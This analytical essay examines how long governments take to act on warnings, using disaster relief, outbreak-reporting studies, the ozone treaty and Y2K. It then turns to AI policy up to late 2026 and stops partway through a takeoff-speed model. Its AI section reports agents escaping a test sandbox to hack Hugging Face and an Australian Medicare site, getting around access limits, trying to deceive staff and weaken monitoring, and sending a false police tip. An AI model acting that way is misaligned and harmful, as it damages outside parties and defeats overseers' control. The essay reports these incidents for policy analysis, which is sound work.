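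The US president's party won a larger share of the vote when the federal government spent more on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised that share by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about 16 times as much on relief.

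Preparedness was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. That is a saving of about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Allowing for later years and for defences wearing out, they put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. The standard error is large, and implies a saving in the next cycle of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The figures are also averages, and the next project the government might fund would probably save less than those it had already chosen.

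Counties where the president's party had done better in the previous election received more relief, which could make relief look more popular with voters than it was. The researchers therefore included the previous vote in the equation, and the effect remained.

Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals. Relief for a whole community, such as money to clear debris, won no detectable votes. This complicates the usual conclusion that voters reward cures and ignore prevention, because they may value direct payments more than public services. If so, public services such as bank regulation, airport security and lockdowns would earn a government little credit whether they came early or late.

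The study therefore supports the claim that early action goes unrewarded better than it explains why governments suddenly act after a trigger. One possible reason they act is that voters punish a visible failure to respond. Healy and Malhotra found only weak evidence of this. Disaster damage had a small negative effect on the vote, but it was not statistically significant.

Somali famine victims could not vote in donor countries, so aid officials' fear of criticism for wasting money probably mattered more in the Somali case. British ministers knew that closing businesses would be costly but were unsure how much it would help. American regulators worried that tighter rules would reduce lending to poor borrowers.

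In 1976, by contrast, incentives favoured quick action, because the health secretary, David Mathews, thought inaction would be impossible to defend if a pandemic came. The vaccine was cheap by federal standards, any pandemic would arrive within a year, and the 1918 pandemic was widely known. But if incentives can explain both haste and delay, they could explain any outcome. The explanation can be tested only if someone specifies in advance which incentives should produce which behaviour.

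Work on outbreak reporting comes closer to such a test. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys and interviews in which the officials who report outbreaks to the WHO named "political challenges" and fear of damage to tourism and trade as important obstacles. It also cites a comparison of countries with similar ability to detect outbreaks, in which governments with more to lose from trade or travel restrictions, or with stronger opposition at home, tended to report later.

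### Disasters as a biased sample

Four of the five cases became famous because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how governments usually behave. Suppose governments receive 100 accurate warnings of disaster and act in time on 90 of them. Inquiries into the ten disasters that follow would find a neglected warning behind every one. If governments had acted in time on only 10 warnings, inquiries would also find a neglected warning behind each of the 90 disasters. The inquiries therefore cannot show how often governments act on warnings in time.

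Successes are harder to find because they leave little to investigate. The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives collects some in its series *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*, and the latest edition covers outbreaks in 11 countries, according to Global Health NOW (2026). These stories are also a biased sample, since the organisation chooses them to promote its own targets for fast responses. A fairer approach is to measure how long each step took across many outbreaks of all kinds.

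Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, measured how quickly 281 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 were discovered and publicly reported. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery was 23 days, and to the first public report, 32 days. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the sample to 347 outbreaks and found medians of 20 and 32 days. Discovery was fastest in the Western Pacific, at 5 days, and slowest in Africa, at 27.

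Health services discovered outbreaks about 5.5 per cent faster each year, but public reporting became only about 2.5 per cent faster. New international rules have obliged governments since 2007 to report serious outbreaks to the WHO promptly, but Kluberg and colleagues found no significant change afterwards in the delay before public reporting. Fear for trade and tourism may be holding back reports, though poor communications could have the same effect.

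Kluberg and colleagues drew their sample of outbreaks from the WHO's published bulletins. An outbreak that local staff stopped after a few patients might never appear there, so even this sample probably leaves out many of the quickest responses.

### The 7-1-7 target

More recent studies use a target called 7-1-7, which Resolve to Save Lives developed and Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021. The target is for a health service to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete its early response within 7 days of notification. For a disease that is new to an area, emergence means the day the first patient had symptoms. The early response consists of up to seven steps, including sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory, and starting to treat patients safely.

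*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of the target, on 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 1,435 events in Thailand. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) measures similar steps in 83 outbreaks across Africa.

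| Study | Period | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to notify | Median days to respond | Met the full 7-1-7 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 27% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues | January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Moussana and colleagues | 2024 | 83 | 4 | 0 | 1 (to start) | Not measured |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Officials in Bochner and colleagues' study picked serious events that represented the risks their countries faced, whereas the Thai study included every infectious disease event that met the national reporting criteria and had usable dates. Moussana and colleagues measured detection time up to when the first patient reached a health facility, and response time up to when the response began. Government staff supplied the dates in all three studies, and they have some reason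 to make their own performance look better.

Even so, delays typically last days, far less than in the famous cases. 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) reviews 1,680 outbreaks, most of them the Thai ones, and reports that no country's health system meets the 7-1-7 target every time. The most widespread cause of delay is patients waiting to seek care, rather than ministers ignoring warnings.

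Public health staff respond much faster to some diseases than to others. In Thailand, they completed the early response on time in 99 per cent of events involving the most dangerous diseases, compared with 83 per cent of all events. In Bochner and colleagues' study, the median time to complete it was 3 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers but 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles and polio. Health workers know measles well and have a vaccine for it, so a lack of knowledge or of a remedy doesn't explain the slower response. But the vaccine still has to reach people, and a campaign costs money. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* recommends emergency funds that local officials can draw on immediately.

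According to *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks*, poorer countries typically take months to start vaccinating after an outbreak begins. In the paper's simulations, starting within 15 days reduced cases and deaths by about 80 per cent for cholera, and by up to 55 per cent for measles in places where few people were already vaccinated. Governments can therefore be slow to act even when an outbreak is beyond doubt. They may be quick mainly when the danger is frightening or the response is easy to start.

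Medians also don't show the rare long delays that do the most damage. The slowest detection in Bochner and colleagues' sample took 157 days. *The geography of waiting* describes a 2022 outbreak in Uganda of Sudan virus disease, a close relative of Ebola, that spread for about six weeks before doctors confirmed a case. The first known victim of the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, probably died on 28 December 2013, and the WHO received notice 85 days later.

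A slow response helps turn an outbreak into an epidemic, so the worst epidemics follow slow responses even though most outbreaks can meet fairly quick ones. Diseases can also escape control for other reasons. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* examines the 2009 influenza pandemic and concludes that more urgent testing might have brought global alerts forward by about a week, but that the virus would by then have spread throughout Mexico and the United States.

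These samples show that health officials do not usually ignore warnings. They are much less informative about the decisions that ministers were slow to make in the famous cases, because sending investigators costs little and offends almost nobody. For expensive decisions, the best evidence comes from cases where governments acted on a warning before the worst harm occurred.

### The ozone treaty

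In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They based their argument on laboratory chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without a triggering event.

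International action took longer. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production. They later strengthened it into a ban. The treaty came 13 years after the warning and 28 months after the discovery of the hole.

Governments responded to ozone depletion very slowly by the measures used for the other crises, and the interval after the apparent trigger was longer than any in the table. They still acted soon enough to avoid far greater damage, because the gases accumulated over decades. It is unclear whether the ozone hole was the trigger. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks were not based on it, because scientists had not yet established its cause. If he was right, governments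 restricted a profitable industry mainly because of a forecast.

Governments had some advantages in acting on CFCs. A handful of companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest expected to be able to sell substitutes. Skin cancer, the main harm people feared, was easy for voters in rich countries to understand. Governments could also start with spray cans, the easiest use to replace.

### The year-2000 repairs

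Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Some programmers pointed this out in the 1970s, and a 1993 article by Peter de Jager in the trade magazine *Computerworld* brought it to wide attention. In February 1998, President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American government's repairs. Companies and governments worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, by the usual estimates, and there were only scattered failures when 2000 began.

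Critics took the quiet new year as proof of a false alarm, and pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also avoided serious trouble. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both sides have a point. The fault was real, and programmers corrected it in many systems, but some of the spending probably achieved little.

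Two things made early action easier than in most crises. Everyone knew the date the harm would come, so nobody could argue for waiting to see whether it would. A bank that failed to repair its programs would also have suffered the losses itself, so much of the work went ahead without a government order.

### How far the pattern holds

Capable governments can receive a credible warning and still wait months or years, until harm is visible, before acting. This is well established, since it has happened in several countries, under different parties, and with dangers as different as terrorism, bank failures and famine. The evidence that governments usually behave this way is much weaker, since it comes from cases that became famous because governments failed.

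Governments acted within weeks of a trigger in four crises where the harm was sudden or shocking, but not during England's second wave, in agreeing the ozone treaty or in many measles outbreaks.

The most useful comparisons are between cases where similar officials faced a similar danger twice: the American government in 1999 and 2001, aid donors to Somalia in 2011 and 2017, and British ministers in the autumn of 2020 and during the spread of the Delta variant in 2021. In each pair, the faster response had an advantage besides better judgement: arrests and a deadline in 1999, safer access in 2017, and restrictions already in force in 2021. The officials of 2017 and 2021 also remembered a recent failure, which is consistent with the finding from Uganda that experience speeds up a response. Because several things changed at once in each pair, these three comparisons cannot show which change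 mattered most.

The cases suggest that early action is more likely when it is cheap, when someone already has the authority to order it, or when a deadline or a recent disaster makes waiting hard to defend. To measure how much more likely, researchers would need to list warnings before their outcomes were known and then follow all of them. Outbreak records come closest to this, but they are incomplete. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports more than a million alerts in South Sudan between January 2013 and July 2023, for everything from infections to pollution and fatal accidents. Officials classed 25 as outbreaks, and only two of those had a complete record of when the outbreak began and when staff detected, reported and responded to it.

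## AI warnings and government responses up to late 2026

Since 2023, leading researchers and the heads of AI companies have warned governments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2026, the companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. No catastrophe had followed by the start of December 2026, so hindsight cannot yet distort anyone's view of the warnings, but they may be false alarms.

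### Possible starting dates

The first warning with wide support among experts was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and thought fears of an AI takeover were unfounded.

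The signatories had expertise and could get heads of government to listen, so the statement passes two of the tests of a credible warning. It does worse on the others, because no AI system of 2023 had done anything close to what the signatories feared, and they proposed no particular action.

A fuller warning came in January 2025, when Bengio and about 100 other experts published the first International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, so they could hardly claim to be unaware of it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety report's three categories of risk: malicious use of AI, malfunctions, and the effects of society's growing dependence on it. The safety report recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely people were to lose control of AI. It was a strategic warning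 that gave no date for a crisis, but it justified inexpensive steps such as making companies report accidents.

The incidents of 2026 were more concrete. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compared them with the reports that alarmed George Tenet in the summer of 2001. She thought the 2026 incidents were easy to dismiss because they had done no serious harm. She proposed a council of AI companies and intelligence officials that would meet weekly and report to a single White House official, who would have to decide what to do about each assessment.

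Others doubted that the incidents were so significant. President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), a conservative commentary in Townhall, attributed claims of imminent attacks by rogue AI more to science fiction than to the state of the technology. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, said that AI available well outside the leading laboratories could already carry out such break-ins. If he is right, the newest models look less exceptional, but the danger is also more widespread.

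| Possible start | What had happened | Time to 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Experts and company heads warn of extinction | 42 months |
| 29 January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | 22 months |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI announces that its models hacked another company | 133 days |

January 2025 is the fairest starting date for judging how quickly governments act on light measures such as incident reporting. July 2026 is fairer for more burdensome measures, such as a power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, because by then officials had an example of a developer losing control of its own system.

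### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models in what it called a highly isolated environment. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They reached the open internet and then, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

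Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day without suspecting its own models, then discovered a breach of its own internal systems on 19 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

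| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 46 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 62 |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | 81 |
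| By 15 October | The commission issues subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 96 |

Nearly all of OpenAI's ten days were recognition lag, since it went public a day after it understood what had happened. A full explanation took much longer. In late July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their assignment therefore left out the following week, when OpenAI had still not recognised its own agents' work.

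Three US federal cyber offices did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's announcement, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to discuss the incident with the administration and members of Congress at the end of July (Moise, *Inteligența artificială a acționat singură timp de patru zile*, 2026).

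It is unclear whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was responding to the break-in. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the agency's inquiry as following the summer's breaches, but Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role. The subpoenas require the two companies to hand over documents but do not limit what either may build or test.

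### The Medicare breach

News of an earlier OpenAI incident took far longer to reach a government. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. It was still 18 June in the United States, so some reports give that date. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

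OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review billions of past test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, they emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

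| Stage | Dates (2026, Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The government could not respond during the first 83 of these 97 days because it did not know about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But the agent broke into a government website, so the government might have detected the breach itself in June. Albanese acknowledged this when he said investigators would also ask why official systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government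 health portal* (2026).

Albanese set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents when he announced the breach. The minister responsible for the website asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. If it does, the breach will have strengthened the case for the law, but Australia will have taken at least 15 weeks from OpenAI's email to propose any binding rule on AI developers.

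### What a reporting deadline would change

Several American proposals would speed up the reporting of AI safety problems. House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk of serious harm.

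Under a 48-hour rule, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach by 14 August, at least 27 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and it would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. Developers would have to monitor their agents more closely to shorten those delays. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said after the Hugging Face attack that developers and government evaluators lacked the means to contain such agents, monitor them and inform the people they affect.

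Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian government website on 2 October. On 20 October, it disclosed that agents working on its own code had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Anthropic revealed on 9 October that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for public data on a state website. Anthropic took another 17 days to confirm that the state was Georgia and that the data concerned voters.

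### Binding and voluntary measures

| Measure | Date | Binding? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023, repealed 20 January 2025 | Partly | Followed the alarm of spring 2023 |
| California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) | Signed 29 September 2025 | Yes | Earlier debate on catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | Yes | Earlier debate on catastrophic risk |
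| US order on examining models before release | June 2026 | No | Apparently a reaction to hacking risks |
| EU powers to enforce rules on general-purpose AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes | Planned since 2024 |
| California's laws on AI evaluators and auditors | 9 September 2026 | Yes | Legislators introduced the bills in 2025 |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | 25 September 2026 | No | Uncertain |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | No | Followed the summer's incidents |
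| US agencies' advice on handling incidents | 16 October 2026 | No | Followed the summer's incidents |

Every binding measure in the table was in force or in preparation before the Hugging Face attack. The measures that clearly followed the summer's incidents are all voluntary.

President Biden's 2023 order came five months after the statement on extinction, though the White House had been working on AI policy before then. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. This was binding, but they only had to provide information. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

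The European Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The EU had already fixed that date in its 2024 AI Act, which the Commission first proposed in 2021, so the timing was not a response to the announcement. The powers include fines for developers of general-purpose models, so they could prove decisive, depending on how the Commission uses them.

California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. As passed in 2025, the law counts an ordinary loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack probably did not qualify. National Law Review expects laws in California, New York, Illinois and two other states to remain the standard companies must meet, because Congress is unlikely to override them.

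At the federal level, Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary system for the government to examine new models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the risk of cyberattacks, which would make it a response to a warning before any trigger. In the September accord, the heads of six companies agreed to internal controls, teams to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to follow up the auditors' findings. Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Four days after the announcement of the channel with China, Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

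On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its work includes reviewing how the government learns of AI breaches. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its findings are due in early February 2027, almost seven months after the Hugging Face attack.

The same administration could act faster on exports. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, of working for China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist 25 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department had been investigating the company for smuggling long before the report, so the full delay was much longer than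 25 days. Export law already gave the department the power to blacklist a company, while no federal agency has a comparable power to restrict a dangerous AI model at home.

### Congress and the November elections

Only Congress could create such a power, and it had several bills to consider. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced a bill on frontier model safety in June, before the attack (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). By September, OpenAI itself was asking for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

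Senators from both parties began to negotiate a bill that month. According to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, they were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If so, the resignation did more to start the talks than the attack two months earlier. But the elections were near, and by 16 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to pass anything before the vote had essentially gone. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

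Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though many may have been thinking of electricity bills. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* also cites polls suggesting that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if these slow development. The American disaster studies, by contrast, found that voters did not reward preparedness, but it is easier to tell a pollster you want rules than to vote for a party because it passed them.

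A new law is unlikely to pass soon. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, more than the Democrats have in either. National Law Review expects hearings first and thinks that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Measures with support in both parties, such as incident reporting, are more likely to pass.

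How quickly governments act will also depend on how much certainty the law requires. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed a near-term threat of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. No incident that the companies have disclosed has done harm on that scale (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Officials would have to show that a disaster was close, and with AI, as with famine, that proof may arrive too late. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the thresholds.

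### Restraint as a policy

Trump's supporters would dispute that any of this was a delay. The president has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage (ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)). In September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, argued similarly that "the risk of not being first is high". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies might exploit fears about safety to obtain rules that keep out competitors.

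Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. The companies' own warnings are also not always good evidence of what they expect. On 26 October Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have legal reasons to list even remote dangers. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain this way.

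Restraint is a considered choice when it rests on the argument about China, which recognizes a real disadvantage of slowing down, but not when it rests on dismissing the warnings as a hoax. The administration also weakened its case by settling on voluntary measures in September before asking the Super Intelligence Force to assess the risks. A government that chooses to wait needs to watch the danger closely, but WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes staff and budget cuts at the cybersecurity agency that Easterly used to lead.

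In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that international AI governance had failed because the United States and China put national advantage first, other countries feared losing access to the technology, and international bodies could not enforce rules. They did not blame ignorance or any one president. They expected rapid progress only after a crisis severe enough to overcome these obstacles, as the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident did when it led to new safety agreements.

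The months since then fit their prediction, because incidents that hurt nobody have produced mostly voluntary measures. But this is a weak test over a short period. Their historical examples are also a biased sample of well-known disasters. Their argument is about binding international agreements, which are harder to achieve than a national law on reporting incidents.

### How fast the companies paused

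Companies acted sooner than governments. OpenAI had shut down the experimental model involved by 28 July, eight days after it understood what had happened at Hugging Face. On 18 August, 29 days after that discovery, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training.

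On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Altman matched the promise the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay but made no such commitment.

OpenAI went further on 25 September and paused training of its most capable models. It said it did so because an agent had got around a limit on its internet access five days earlier, although some reports linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

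Executives could order these pauses without asking a legislature, and could decide how far a pause went and when it ended. The count of days starts too late if staff had already warned of the problem. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

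A joint slowdown also carries legal risk. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating. Each company can still pause alone, but it risks falling behind the others.

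## What the past delays imply for a fast AI takeoff

A delay between warning and action does harm only if it outlasts the time available. Nobody knows how much time there is to prevent a disaster from advanced AI, but many people who study the risk fear that a fast takeoff would leave too little. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments that act fast in an emergency have usually done little for a long time beforehand.
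2. They will treat AI no differently.
3. The delay that matters therefore starts at the first credible warning, not at the trigger.
4. A fast takeoff would reach the point of no return before a delay of that length had passed.

If all four are true, governments will act too late. In symbols, a government acts in time only if

L < W

where *L* is its warning-to-action interval and *W* is the time from the same warning to the point of no return.

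*W* also includes any time between the warning and the start of the takeoff, so a fast takeoff does not by itself make the fourth premise true. Suppose a government takes 80 days to act, as Britain did from the first COVID-19 alert to the lockdown, and a takeoff passes the point of no return in 14 days. The government still acts in time if a credible warning comes more than 66 days before the takeoff begins. The attacks of September 2001 lasted one morning, but they came 229 days after Richard Clarke's memorandum. A fast takeoff is most dangerous if nobody gives an early warning, or if officials wait for the takeoff itself to convince them.

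In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. He argued that people would have no time to deliberate during a fast takeoff, so the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. Later writers mostly call a takeoff slow if it lasts years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

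### Growth during an 80-day delay

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is one of the few measures of AI progress with a well-studied doubling time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later corrected recent results downwards by up to 20 per cent. The paper estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are closer to four months.

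The measure has serious limits. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable, and long tasks are not necessarily dangerous ones. The four-month doubling time therefore describes recent progress on one kind of work and does not measure a takeoff. The table below applies the formula for exponential growth to four of the historical delays, and the shorter doubling times in it are hypothetical.

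| Delay | Growth if doubling takes four months | If it takes one month | If it takes one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days (Britain, from trigger to lockdown) | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 31 days (Somalia, from famine declaration to funding) | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 22-fold |
| 80 days (Britain, from first alert to lockdown) | 1.6-fold | 6-fold | 2,800-fold |
| 158 days (Somalia, from famine forecast to funding) | 2.5-fold | 37-fold | 6 million-fold |

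At the recent pace, a government as slow as Britain's would face AI that could handle tasks 1.6 times as long as it could when the warning came. Most of the government's plans would probably still make sense. With a one-week doubling time, the same government would face AI unlike anything its advisers had seen. The formula is unreliable over long periods, since shortages of chips, electricity or data would slow growth long before it reached 6 million-fold, the largest figure in the table.

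To turn these rates into a deadline, one would have to know how much growth is too much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the point of no return comes after ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth:

- With a four-month doubling time, *W* is 40 months. Every delay in the earlier cases, counted from its fairest starting date, would be short enough, including the 37 months before the bank bailout of 2008.
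- With a one-month doubling time, *W* is ten months. The bailout would come more than two years too late, but the responses to COVID-19 and the Somali famine would be in time.
- With a one-week doubling time, *W* is 70 days. Britain's lockdown, 53 days after the WHO's declaration, would be in time, as would the swine flu law of 1976, at 63 days. The famine response would be almost three months late.

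### Estimates of takeoff speed

During a takeoff, the doubling time would shrink. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, examines how this could happen. AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers and design better systems, which would do the research faster still. The paper focuses on software because developers can use an improved program almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

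Whether this loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, analyses the question with a standard model from economics, which can be written as

g = c × I^λ ÷ A^β

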